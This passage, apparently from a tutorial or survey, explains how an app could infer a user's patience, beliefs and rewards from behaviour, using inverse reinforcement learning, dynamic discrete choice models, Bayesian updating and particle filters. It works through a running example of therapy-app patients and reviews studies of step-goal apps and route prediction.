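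Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance data, in which people paid 25% of their drug costs until their yearly total reached $2,510, then the full cost up to $5,726. A prescription just below the limit costs the patient the same as one far below it, but it brings the full price closer. Someone who ignores the future would cut back only after reaching the limit, while a forward-looking person would start earlier.

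Suppose the therapy programme requires three sessions, and each is equally unpleasant. A patient three steps away then faces the same burden as one two steps away but a more distant recovery. Subtracting the equation for two steps from the one for three removes the burden:

L₃ − L₂ = k × [(m₂ − m₃) − (m₁ − m₂)]

Say the patient exercises on 37% of days when three steps away, 63% when two steps away and 93% when one step away. The equation becomes −1.06 = k × (−1.13), so k is 0.94. If p is 0.6, γ is 0.61. A patient with γ = 0.6 would produce these percentages, so the estimate is right apart from rounding. The calculation doesn't require the burden or the worth of recovery, but it does require p. If the app had assumed p = 0.3, the same record would have given γ = 0.76.

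It also required the sessions to be equally unpleasant. If the shoulder hurts less as it heals, the patient exercises more near the end for a reason unrelated to patience, and the app will wrongly attribute the increase to the approaching reward.

Abbring and Daljord prove that one such restriction narrows the discount factor to a list of separate values, with only finitely many outside the immediate neighbourhood of 1. Many researchers had assumed that it left only one value, but in an example with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data equally well. This can happen because a person who cares little about a large future difference can react just like one who cares a lot about a small difference, and the size of the difference also depends on the discount factor.

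The therapy calculation gives a single answer because skipping leaves the patient where they were, which makes the future difference grow steadily with γ. Abbring and Daljord show that the answer is also unique when the alternative is to stop for good, provided the future difference the person responds to isn't zero. In other cases, a restriction may allow several values of γ, and an app could narrow them down by combining restrictions, since the true value must satisfy all of them. If no value does, at least one assumption is wrong, which an app could never detect using the unrestricted model.

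Discounting is harder to identify in present-biased patients. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) studies β-δ discounters who foresee their own future bias. Two restrictions generally leave a finite number of possible pairs of β and δ. For example, with ten periods and restrictions in the first two, there are at most 9 × 8 = 72 pairs, and possibly far fewer.

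In practice, β and δ are hard to estimate precisely on their own. A person choosing today weighs everything in the next period by the product β × δ, so data determine the product well. The two numbers have separate effects only through what the person expects to do later, and these effects are much harder to detect. In the team's simulations of a three-period problem, the product was easy to estimate precisely but β and δ individually were not. A patient with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.98 could look much like one with no present bias and a discount factor of 0.49.

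Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for preference reversals or a willingness to limit one's own future choices. On Sunday, the app could ask whether the patient wants to commit to Monday's session, perhaps by booking it with a friend. A patient who accepts and would otherwise have skipped is probably present-biased. One who declines may be unbiased, or may be present-biased but not expect to skip.

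### Different environments and different people

Shaping terms depend on the transitions as well as on γ, so a second environment can reveal them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, behaviour under two different sets of transition probabilities can determine the rewards up to a constant. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) summarises those conditions. For example, the app might observe the same patient following two routines that succeed at different rates.

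This assumes that the patient's rewards and discount factor are the same in both environments, and that the app knows what the patient believes about each. It also works only for rewards attached to actions. The thrill at the halfway point comes from an outcome, so the patient still feels it in the new routine, and the terms cancel as they did in the earlier sum.

Data from several people who have the same rewards but different discount factors can also help determine those rewards. If the discount factors are known, two people can be enough, again up to a constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the discount factors are unknown. Each additional person contributes one equation for every combination of state and action, but adds only one unknown value per state, plus a discount factor. With enough people,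 the equations outnumber the unknowns, and most wrong discount factors can no longer fit the data.

They tested this in three small simulated worlds by trying every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three simulated people in each world, only the true discount factors could explain everyone's behaviour. With two people in the simplest world, every combination could explain it, and about 40% of the resulting reward functions did badly on new tasks. One of their two practical algorithms ranked the simulated people correctly by patience but didn't recover the exact values. In the simplest world, it estimated them as roughly 0, 0.35 and 1.

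Those simulations used exact policies and known transitions, which an app never has. The method also assumes that people share the same rewards, which is a more serious obstacle in therapy. A and C differ in how much they want to recover, but the method would have to explain this as a difference in patience.

### Choosing what to show the user

An assistant can create informative situations instead of waiting for them to arise. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with a maze containing three goals. A person who always walks to the nearest goal never reveals that the other two are also goals, however often they repeat the maze, but they soon reveal another if a new maze puts it closest.

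Their method keeps a posterior over reward functions. In each round, it looks for the environment T that solves

max over T of min over π of the average over R of [V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

V* is the best achievable value if the rewards are R, and V(π, R, T) is the value of following policy π. The expression in brackets is the loss from not knowing the rewards. The method picks the environment where even the best compromise policy would lose the most, then updates the posterior based on what the person does there. This avoids using the person's time to learn details that would never affect a decision.

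Other methods choose what to show or ask a person by how much the response should reveal about their rewards. In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues generate environments that should be highly informative in this way, and report that this improves reward learning. Most earlier methods asked about one state at a time. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to requests for longer sequences of actions, and tests it in simulated grid worlds.

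These methods all focus on rewards, but the principle also applies to A, B and C. The table shows what each would do two steps from recovery, without choice noise, if the app changed one thing.

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus worth 1 for today's session | Exercises | Exercises | Exercises |
| An extra prize worth 7 on recovery | Skips | Skips | Exercises |
| A routine the user believes works 80% of the time | Skips | Exercises | Skips |
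| Two sessions a day instead of one | Exercises | Skips | Skips |

The bonus might be the best way to get someone moving, but it doesn't help the app tell which of the three users it has. If the users are equally likely, each of the other changes provides 0.92 bits of information about which one it is, and any two of them are enough to tell the users apart. Doubling the sessions works on A because it halves the wait between steps, which raises the discount factor per step from 0.1 to √0.1 (about 0.32), just above the threshold of 0.29.

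Changing the timing can even separate patience from confidence, which is impossible using the ordinary log. Halving the wait multiplies k by 1 + 1/√γ, whatever p is. For the two patients who behaved identically, with γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.82, the factors are 2.29 and 2.11. This difference is small, so it would take a long time to detect in noisy records.

These tests would also be harder to run in practice than they look in the table. A clinician may not allow two sessions a day. B may not believe that a routine works 80% of the time, even when told so, and a prize worth seven sessions' burden may be expensive. Each test also takes days, and the patient may be about to quit.

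### Fixing one parameter with a separate task

A quicker option is to measure one parameter separately and estimate the rest from the exercise log. In the three-session example, the log determined k, and γ could then be calculated from k and a plausible value of p. The app could estimate p by asking the patient how likely today's session is to help, assuming the patient acts on the probability they state. Changing the assumed p from 0.6 to 0.3 raised the estimate of γ from 0.61 to 0.76, so the app should include the uncertainty about p in its estimate of γ instead of treating the patient's answer as exact.

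It could instead take γ from a money task, but this assumes that people discount recovery as they discount money, which is doubtful. If the money task gives a γ of 0.98 per day, p must be about 0.02 to keep k at 0.94. The model still fits the log perfectly, but it now describes a patient who expects one session in fifty to work and values recovery at about 300 times the burden of a session.

If the patient says about half the sessions help, the money-based γ is the most likely source of the error. Asking for p as well as measuring γ therefore gives the app a check that neither the log nor the money task can provide alone.

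## Inverse reinforcement learning from records of daily behaviour

Once an app has measured or assumed the quantities that can't be estimated from an exercise log alone, it can estimate the rest from the log. Computer scientists do this with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and economists, who started earlier, use dynamic discrete choice models. Both groups look for the parameter values that make the recorded actions most likely.

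### Guess, solve, compare, adjust

Suppose the app has a two-week log. The patient spent ten days two steps from recovery and exercised on five of them, then spent four days one step away and exercised on all four. The app takes the other quantities at their default values, with τ = 1, and estimates only the burden:

1. Guess a burden.
2. Solve the patient's decision problem. Start with every state worth 0, apply Bellman's equation to each state, and repeat until the values stop changing.
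3. Convert the action values into probabilities with the softmax rule, and multiply the probabilities of the 14 recorded actions to get the likelihood.
4. Move the guess in the direction that raises the likelihood and go back to step 2. Stop when no move raises it.

| Guessed burden | Chance of exercising two steps away | One step away | Sessions expected in the 14 days | Likelihood, compared with the best row |
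|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 95% | 11.0 | 38% |
| 1 | 63% | 93% | 10.0 | 79% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 91% | 8.7 | 100% |
| 2 | 38% | 89% | 7.4 | 67% |
| 3 | 16% | 81% | 4.9 | 3% |

The log contains nine sessions. A burden of 1 would produce too many sessions and a burden of 2 too few, and the search gives an estimate of about 1.45. However, any burden from about 0.1 to 2.6 is compatible with the log at the usual 95% level, even though the app had the correct values for everything else about the patient.

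Economists call this procedure the nested fixed point algorithm, because it solves the decision problem again for every guess the search tries. This is easy with two states, but a realistic model might track 20 levels of progress, 10 of pain, 3 of sleep and 7 days of the week, which makes 4,200 states. As Rawat and Rust explain, the number of operations in each round of the fastest standard solver grows with the cube of the number of states. With 4,200 states, each round takes about 74 billion operations, and every guess needs several rounds.

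### Two routes to the same formula

The simplest softmax rule gives the default patient a 67% chance of exercising two steps from recovery, but the table gives 63%. The simple rule adds noise to today's choice and then values the future as though the patient will choose perfectly from tomorrow. The table instead uses the soft Bellman equation from Reddy and colleagues' method, which with a temperature makes the value of a state

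V(s) = τ × log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

Economists explain choice noise as the result of hidden influences, such as a bad night's sleep, that add a random amount to each action's value every day. If these amounts are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the softmax formula gives the exact probability of each action, and V is the average value of the best action, including its random amount. Two steps from recovery, V is 2.46 instead of 1.80, because the patient can take advantage of good days and skip bad ones.

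Ziebart and colleagues reached the same equations in 2010 without any hidden influences. Many policies would produce the same totals as the record, such as the same number of sessions and recoveries. Their method, maximum-entropy IRL, picks the most random of these policies, so that it assumes nothing the data don't require. With one state and two actions, this amounts to choosing the probability q of exercising that maximises

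q × Q(exercise) + (1 − q) × Q(skip) + τ × H(q)

where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy. Setting the slope to zero gives

Q(exercise) − Q(skip) = τ × ln(q / (1 − q))

which is the softmax rule again. This also explains why counting sessions was a good guide in the search. When the reward is a weighted sum of such totals, Rawat and Rust show that the slope of the log-likelihood is the recorded total minus the predicted one, with later days discounted.

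The two readings have matching formulas but imply different help, and we can't tell from the log which is right. If the patient skipped sessions for good reasons that the app couldn't see, a reminder would only be a nuisance. If skipping them was a mistake, a reminder might be welcome. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, treats departures from the best action as mistakes and uses the simple rule.

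### Avoiding the repeated solving

Hotz and Miller found a shortcut in 1993. How often people choose each action reflects how they value the future, so an analyst can work backwards from the frequencies to the values. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the analyst calculates the future total of each feature once, then fits the weights with an ordinary logit regression. The equations that turned user B's two percentages into a burden and a value of recovery are based on the same idea.

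The shortcut is unreliable when there is little data. In the two-week log, the patient never skipped a session when one step from recovery, so the recorded chance of skipping there is 0. The method uses the logarithm of that chance, which is infinite. An analyst can smooth the frequencies first, but then the estimate depends on how they are smoothed. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) instead replace the raw frequencies with the probabilities the fitted model predicts, fit again and repeat. If the estimates converge, the result is the same as that of the full search, with less computation.

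Newer methods also need no model of the transitions. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, train neural networks directly on records of a state, the action taken and the state that followed. They maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions while penalising violations of the soft Bellman equation, so one optimisation replaces the nested loops. They prove that the method converges to the right answer under their assumptions, which include an action whose reward is known in advance. In simulations of the bus-engine problem, including a version with a very large number of states, the method matched or beat existing ones.

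van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that some questions don't require the true rewards at all. They use the logarithm of each action's probability as a stand-in reward. For the default patient two steps from recovery, that is −0.47 for exercising and −0.98 for skipping. The stand-in differs from the true reward only by shaping terms, so the difference in value between two policies, such as the patient's current habits and exercising every day, comes out right. Their method also supplies confidence intervals, which flexible IRL methods usually lack. But it takes the discount factor as known, and the comparison holds only while the transition probabilities stay the same, so it can't predict the effect of a better routine.

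These methods save computing time, which matters to a company with millions of users. But they don't add information, so they can't make up for the shortage of data in a therapy app that has only 28 decisions from one patient.

### A model of people losing weight

Some of the most complete applications to health come from a group at the University of California. *Behavioral modeling in weight loss interventions* (Aswani, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a model of people in a weight-loss programme, and *Behavioral Analytics for Myopic Agents* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) uses it to plan treatment. The data came from a five-month trial in which 30 overweight adults at risk of diabetes received an app, an activity monitor and clinic visits.

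In the model, each person chooses how much to eat and how many steps to walk each day. They dislike being heavy the next day, departing from their usual diet or activity, and falling short of a step goal. For each person, the researchers estimated their usual step count, their usual calorie intake in the short and long term, how strongly they responded to goals, how much meeting a goal strengthened that response, and how much a clinic visit changed their eating and activity.

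The rest of the model was fixed rather than estimated. A standard physiological formula converted food and steps into weight. The strength of people's attachment to their habits and the rates at which habits and motivation change were set to the same values for everyone, because earlier work had found that predictions barely depended on them. Fixing these values is reasonable for forecasting, but the same insensitivity means that the data provide little information about them. The model also assumes that people look only one day ahead, so it can't be used to estimate how patient anyone is, and a lack of concern for distant health has to be attributed to something other than impatience.

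Mintz and colleagues report that the earlier study compared the model's predictions with those of a standard machine-learning algorithm on data left out of the fitting. For their own test, they simulated 30 people using parameters estimated from the trial and let an algorithm set step goals and allocate a limited number of clinic visits. In the real trial, 18 people lost at least 5% of their weight with seven visits each. In the simulations, the algorithm achieved similar success with 40–60% of the visits. A simpler rule, which gave more visits to people close to the 5% target and set goals 10% above their recent steps, needed 80–95%.

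The advantage over the simple rule is substantial, but the simulated people followed the same model that the algorithm used for planning. Real patients would not follow that model, so the saving is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. *An Adaptive Optimization Approach to Personalized Financial Incentives* (2023) presents a later model that adds people's response to payments and their daily decision whether to record what they eat.

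### A step-goal app tested on people

The same group turned the activity half of the model into CalFit, an iPhone app that sets a new step goal each day. Zhou, Mintz and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Mobile Fitness Apps using Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a user chooses the number of steps that maximises

Utility = −(steps − baseline)² − w × (shortfall from the goal)

The baseline is the number of steps the user would take without a goal, and w is their responsiveness to goals. Exceeding the goal brings no extra satisfaction. The responsiveness changes from day to day:

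w tomorrow = 0.85 × w today + μ if the user met the goal

For each user, the app estimates the baseline, the starting value of w, and the boost μ by minimising the total gap between recorded and predicted steps. The researchers fixed the value 0.85, which sets how quickly motivation fades and is unrelated to the discount factor.

For a user with a baseline of 6,000 steps, a w of 3,000 and a μ of 450, each extra step below the goal adds 3,000 to the utility by reducing the shortfall, but subtracts about twice the number of steps above the baseline. The two effects balance at 6,000 + 3,000/2 = 7,500 steps, which is the most that any goal can get this user to walk today.

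| Goal | Steps taken | Goal met | w tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6,000 | Yes | 3,000 |
| 7,500 | 7,500 | Yes | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | No | 2,550 |

An impossible goal gradually reduces the user's responsiveness to goals, while an easy one makes little use of it. After a week of missing a 10,000-step goal, the user's responsiveness, w, has fallen to about 960 and they walk only 6,480 steps a day. The app chooses the sequence of goals that maximises the lowest predicted daily step count, and refits the model every week.

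In a ten-week pilot with 13 students, six received these personal goals and seven received a constant goal of 10,000 steps. Daily steps rose by 700 in the first group and fell by 1,520 in the second.

*Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) describes the main trial, which followed 64 university employees for ten weeks. For the first week, everyone received the same goals, rising from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. The app then randomly assigned 34 people to personal goals and 30 to a constant goal of 10,000. Daily steps fell by 390 with personal goals and by 1,350 with the constant goal. The difference of 960 steps has a 95% confidence interval of 90 to 1,830.

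| Average daily steps | Constant goal | Personal goals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 7,462 | 7,623 | 161 |
| Week 4 | 7,834 | 8,094 | 260 |
| Week 6 | 7,183 | 6,958 | −225 |
| Week 8 | 6,770 | 7,237 | 467 |
| Week 9 | 6,855 | 7,129 | 274 |
| Week 10 | 6,471 | 7,549 | 1,078 |

The researchers believe that early enthusiasm hid the benefit of personal goals until it wore off. The overall trend fits that explanation, but the gap in the final week is more than twice as large as in any other week shown, so it is hard to know whether it would have lasted. Only 33 of the 64 people used the app without a break of a week or more. The team also did not measure how much people walked before they had an app, so the trial can't show that personal goals made anyone more active than usual.

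Crediting the inferred utility function would take more evidence, because a constant goal of 10,000 steps is easy to beat, as the model predicts. An earlier trial used a much simpler rule, which set each goal at the 60th percentile of the last ten days' steps and paid people for meeting it. Zhou and colleagues report that this rule had an advantage of 1,130 steps over constant goals. The payments make a direct comparison unfair, but these results don't show that IRL beats a percentile rule. In the pilot paper, Zhou and colleagues say they can't tell whether the algorithm helped or whether any varying goal would have done as well.

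How often people met their goals is a rough check on the model. Users can only just reach a well-chosen goal, so random variation alone should make them miss about half. In week 10, the group with personal goals missed about two-thirds. The app may have overestimated how responsive people were, or they may have walked without their phones.

### Routes from Google Maps

The largest application of IRL to people has been in navigation, where data are plentiful. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate what travellers want from a route. Rawat and Rust say that travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model has 360 million parameters. The team measured route quality by how often a suggested route exactly matched the one people took, and by this measure the model's routes were 16–24% better worldwide.

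The assumptions are much more likely to hold for driving than for therapy. Each trip record shows the driver's destination, and turning into a street reliably leads to that street, so the method doesn't need to estimate transition probabilities or the driver's beliefs. It pools everyone's trips, so it learns what drivers generally prefer and not how they differ from one another. Even with perfect data, a therapy app would have to estimate what its patient believes and how much the future matters to them.

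Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 study of people reading fiction in instalments, which is closer to the exercise problem. Readers weigh the price of the next episode against the enjoyment of continuing the story, much as a patient weighs a session against recovery. The researchers set the value of giving up to 0, as in the running example, and used neural networks to estimate the value of each chapter from its text. Simulations based on these estimates suggested charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free, so that readers don't stop at them.

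### Inferring preferences and biases together

All of these models assume that people pursue their goals consistently. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early paper to drop that assumption. They wrote a program that simulates a planner who may discount hyperbolically and may have false beliefs, then used Bayes' rule to infer a joint posterior over preferences, discounting and beliefs from the planner's actions.

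In one of their examples, a person walks through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. The person passes the turning for the nearer branch and ends up in the farther one, which is on the way to the café. They probably set out for the café and gave in to temptation, since someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch. Another person takes a long detour to the café that avoids the doughnut shops, which suggests that they foresaw the temptation. A model without such biases could explain both routes only as noise or as the result of odd preferences.

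The same reasoning applies to a present-biased patient who values Monday's session at 0.4 on Sunday evening and at −0.1 on Monday morning. With τ = 0.2, the patient has an 88% chance of booking the session on Sunday and a 62% chance of skipping it on Monday, so they book and then skip in 55% of weeks. An unbiased patient values the session equally on both days. If q is their chance of choosing it each time, they book and then skip with probability q(1 − q), which is never above 25%. Four such weeks in a row therefore favour present bias by at least 23 to 1, and raise its probability from 50% to about 96%.

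Including present bias in the model also changes what the patient seems to want. The best explanation without it is that the benefit of a session exactly equals its burden, so the patient doesn't care either way. If the model includes present bias, the benefit is 1.8 times the burden, and the patient wants to exercise but keeps failing to start.

Evans and colleagues also showed their scenarios to human participants and asked them to interpret the choices. Like the model, participants attributed the choices to systematic departures from the best plan, and they seemed to allow for these departures when judging what the walker preferred. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret each other's choices. It is weaker evidence that the inferences are correct, because the walkers were fictional and observers can share a mistaken theory of temptation. The scenarios were also small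 enough for the program to solve exactly.

Later researchers inferred people's biases from their behaviour instead of listing possible biases in advance. Reddy and colleagues, for example, inferred players' beliefs about how a spacecraft moves. Others tried to learn a person's entire planning process.

### When the model of the person is wrong

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues tested whether a model could learn people's biases from their behaviour and use them to infer rewards. They trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, then used it to infer those people's rewards. Learning the bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network was only an approximate planner, and using it in place of an exact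 one lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases. For a therapy app, that would mean adding a term for present bias and estimating its size, rather than relying on a flexible model to discover it from 28 days of data.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) showed that, in the worst case, small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. But they proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Experiments with simulated and human data supported the theory. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, even if it never becomes perfect.

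Both kinds of sensitivity appear in the exercise example. Suppose the patient's burden is 1, but they skip an extra 3% of days because of travel, which the model leaves out. Two steps from recovery, the chance of exercising falls from 63% to 60%, and the app raises its estimate of the burden only to about 1.1. One step from recovery, the chance falls from 93% to 90%, and the estimate rises to about 1.7. Nearly everyone exercises when recovery is so close, so in the model only a large change in burden can explain a few missed sessions. An app should therefore give less weight to inferences from situations where people almost always do the same thing.

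### People who are still learning what they want

A new patient may not yet know which exercises they can tolerate, so their choices may change as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods for inferring biases, including the one by Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's policy stays fixed. They instead study an observer who sees only the choices of someone learning from experience, and prove what the observer can and can't infer.

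The weaker model assumes only that the person improves, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by predicting that the person prefers whatever they chose last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better the favourite is than the other options. For example, someone who has settled on stretching may behave the same way whether they slightly prefer it to strengthening or can't stand strengthening.

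In the other model, the person follows the softmax rule using their current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the true values. Even after learning, the person sometimes chooses a worse option, and how often they do so indicates how close the options are in reward. The observer can therefore estimate the rewards from how often the person has chosen each option so far, and the average error shrinks as the record grows. To do this, the observer has to know the softmax temperature and the sum of the rewards.

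The guarantee applies to long records, but a therapy programme is short. Suppose a patient chooses between stretching and strengthening at random for ten days, then realises that stretching suits them and picks it 80% of the time for the remaining 18 days. Over the four weeks, they choose stretching on about 69% of days, which implies it is worth 0.81τ more to them than strengthening. Their choices after the first ten days imply a difference of 1.39τ. The app could discard the early days, but it would have only 18 choices left, and it would first have to work out when the patient stopped experimenting.

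## Bayesian user models that combine the sources and update during use

One patient's exercise log is short, a questionnaire score contains error, and a money task may measure the wrong kind of patience. An app can combine these three sources with Bayes' rule, which treats both answers and actions as evidence about the patient.

### Three users, two answers and a log

Suppose a new patient is equally likely to be like user A (impatient), B (doubtful that the sessions work) or C (not very interested in recovering). The patient chooses impatiently in a money task, as 60% of users like A and 20% of users like B or C would. The patient then says that sessions have a high chance of success, as 70% of users like A or C would, but only 20% of users like B. These likelihoods are invented, and a real app would have to estimate them from earlier patients.

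| Evidence | Likelihood for A, B and C | Probability of A | Of B | Of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Impatient result in the money task | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| High stated chance of success | 0.7, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Two weeks of skipped sessions | 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The log doesn't change the probabilities, because all three users skip when they are two steps from recovery. Adding choice noise hardly helps. If the patient exercises on five of the 14 days, each probability still moves by less than one percentage point.

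A single day can change the probabilities much more once the patient is one step from recovery. With τ = 1, A skips there on about 1% of days, B on 32% and C on 40%. One skipped session cuts the probability of A from 70% to about 5% and raises that of C to 77%. This is a lot to conclude from one evening, since the patient may have skipped because of a visitor. If the model assumes that everyone skips 5% of days for unrelated reasons, the probability of A falls only to 25%.

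Multiplying likelihoods also assumes that, for a given kind of user, the answers are independent of each other. If an app asked three versions of the same money question and treated the answers as separate evidence, three impatient answers would raise the probability of A from 33% to 93%. But someone who misread the first question probably misread the others too, so the three answers together might be little stronger evidence than one.

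### From a score to a prior

Real patients don't come in three kinds, so an app usually needs a prior over a continuous quantity. Suppose patients' scores for ln k average −4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the task's reliability is 0.8, and this patient scores −2. Pulling the score towards the average in proportion to its unreliability gives a best guess of −2.4. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the uncertainty that remains is

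SD of the prior = SD of the scores × √(reliability × (1 − reliability))

which is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. The prior for k is therefore centred on 0.09 per day, with a 95% range from about 0.03 to 0.29.

This is a prior for how the patient discounts money. If patience about money has a correlation of 0.3 with patience about exercise, as in an earlier illustration, the score's correlation with patience about exercise is √0.8 × 0.3, or 0.27. The best guess is then that the patient is about a third of a standard deviation more impatient about exercise than average, and the range of plausible values is only 4% narrower than before the task. An app that allows for measurement error but not for the difference between money and exercise will give far too narrow a range.

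Daily actions then update the prior. Suppose a questionnaire about exertion gives a burden of 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.4, after allowing for both problems. The two-week log in the earlier example gave an estimate of 1.45, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.64. When both are approximately bell-shaped, Bayes' rule weights each by 1 divided by its variance:

Burden = (1.75/0.4² + 1.45/0.64²) / (1/0.4² + 1/0.64²) = 1.67

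The standard deviation falls to 0.34. The questionnaire has 72% of the weight here, but if the patient behaved the same way for eight weeks, the log would have 61%. An app should compare the two estimates before averaging them. If the questionnaire gave 1.75 and the log gave 5, a combined estimate of 2.7 would fit neither, and the model would probably have left something out.

### Borrowing from other patients

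A hierarchical model estimates all patients together. It assumes that each patient's burden comes from a bell curve with an unknown average and spread, and that each patient's log is noisy evidence about their own burden. The app fits the curve to everyone's logs, then uses it as the prior for each patient.

The estimates vary more across patients than the true burdens do, because they include error. If two-week estimates have a standard deviation of 0.81 across patients and each has a standard error of 0.64, the true burdens have a standard deviation of √(0.81² − 0.64²), or about 0.5. Suppose the average burden is 1.2, and the estimate from each of three patients' own logs is 2.5.

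| Length of the log | Error in the patient's own estimate | Weight on that estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.38 | 12% | 1.35 |
| 14 days | 0.64 | 38% | 1.69 |
| 56 days | 0.32 | 71% | 2.12 |

The model can also let the expected burden depend on a questionnaire score:

Expected burden = a + b × score

The app estimates a and b from earlier patients who have both a score and a log. If the scores are unrelated to how people behave, b comes out near zero and the questionnaire has little effect on the estimate for a new patient. Estimating b well takes many patients, and they need to resemble the new one. A model fitted to young athletes would pull the estimate of an 80-year-old's burden towards the wrong average, most strongly in the first days, when the app has the least data about them.

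A new app has no data from earlier users on which to base a prior. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, filled this gap by assuming that people are close to rational. Their prior gives more probability to policies that are closer to optimal, and the assistant then updates it from the person's actions. The assistant has a list of possible goals, such as the folders a computer user might be looking for, and infers which one the person has in mind.

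Fern and colleagues tested the method on real people in two game-like tasks, where it substantially reduced their work. In a third test, the assistant offered shortcuts to folders and compared favourably with a system other researchers designed for that purpose. For therapy, "close to rational" would have to mean rational given the patient's own beliefs. Otherwise the prior would count against B, who skips sessions and would have good reason to if they really worked only 20% of the time.

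### Tracking a belief that changes

The calculations so far treat the patient's parameters as fixed, but a patient's confidence may rise or fall after every session. A particle filter can follow a hidden quantity that changes. It keeps a large set of imaginary patients, called particles, and repeats three steps every day:

1. Change each particle's hidden state as the model predicts.
2. Multiply its weight by the probability that it would have done what the patient did.
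3. When a few particles have most of the weight, copy those and drop the lightest.

Suppose there are only four particles. They differ in p, the patient's believed chance of success, and in α, the learning rate with which the patient revises that belief. The patient exercises on Monday without making progress, then skips on Tuesday.

| p on Monday | α | Weight after Monday | p on Tuesday | Chance of skipping on Tuesday | Weight after Tuesday |
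|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 16% | 0.18 | 70% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 16% | 0.14 | 72% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 34% | 0.54 | 37% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 34% | 0.42 | 46% | 31% |

Monday's session favours the two particles that represent a confident person. Tuesday's skip favours those that represent a pessimistic person, but it also favours the confident particle in which the person loses confidence faster over the other confident one. That particle ends up with the most weight because it explains both days fairly well. Two days are very little evidence, and a real filter would use hundreds or thousands of particles.

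Each round of copying and dropping in the third step can remove values of a constant quantity such as α but never creates new ones, so the filter may settle on a wrong value by chance. A nested particle filter avoids this by keeping a fixed outer list of parameter values and running a separate inner filter for each one.

### Inferring a faulty memory

Zhu and colleagues used a nested filter in *More Than Irrational*, their November 2025 paper on people who act sensibly on false beliefs. A simulated user stands in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward, so the user has to look at it, remember it and walk to the matching arm. At every step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ.

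The researchers first computed the best way to behave for each of 11 values of θ. Users with perfect memory look once and go straight to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, users look for longer to store several sightings, and with θ = 0.7 they set off, forget and go back to check. With θ = 1, looking is pointless, so they guess.

The filter began with equal probabilities for all 11 values and updated them from the user's moves over 100 steps, which covered several trips through the maze. The average error in θ fell by 90% in the first 45 steps and ended below 0.01. In the paper's step-by-step example, the true value was 0.4, but for a while the filter could not distinguish it from 0.6 because both values lead to similar moves. More steps resolved this ambiguity, but they would not do so for A, B and C.

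The researchers then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen, or tell them where to go. Reminders carried a small penalty and directions a larger one. The assistant learned to leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders and directions to moderately forgetful users, mostly just before they had to choose an arm. When θ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on directions, because those users would forget a reminder almost at once.

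All of these tests used simulated users, who forgot exactly as the filter's model specified, at a constant rate, and always believed reminders. The filter was also given the layout of the maze. The results therefore show that the method can recover a memory limit when its assumptions are true. The problem would be harder in a therapy app, where a patient might remember painful sessions and forget good ones.

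### Models that can only be simulated

A particle filter needs to calculate the probability of each recorded action, which is impractical in some models. Suppose a patient's pain flares up on some days, the app can't detect the flare-ups, and each past flare-up affects the patient's choice today. Over 28 days there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible histories, and the exact likelihood is a sum over all of them. Simulating one history, however, takes almost no time.

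In the simplest form of simulation-based inference, the app repeatedly draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a log with them, and keeps the values if the simulated log resembles the real one. The values it keeps are approximately a sample from the posterior.

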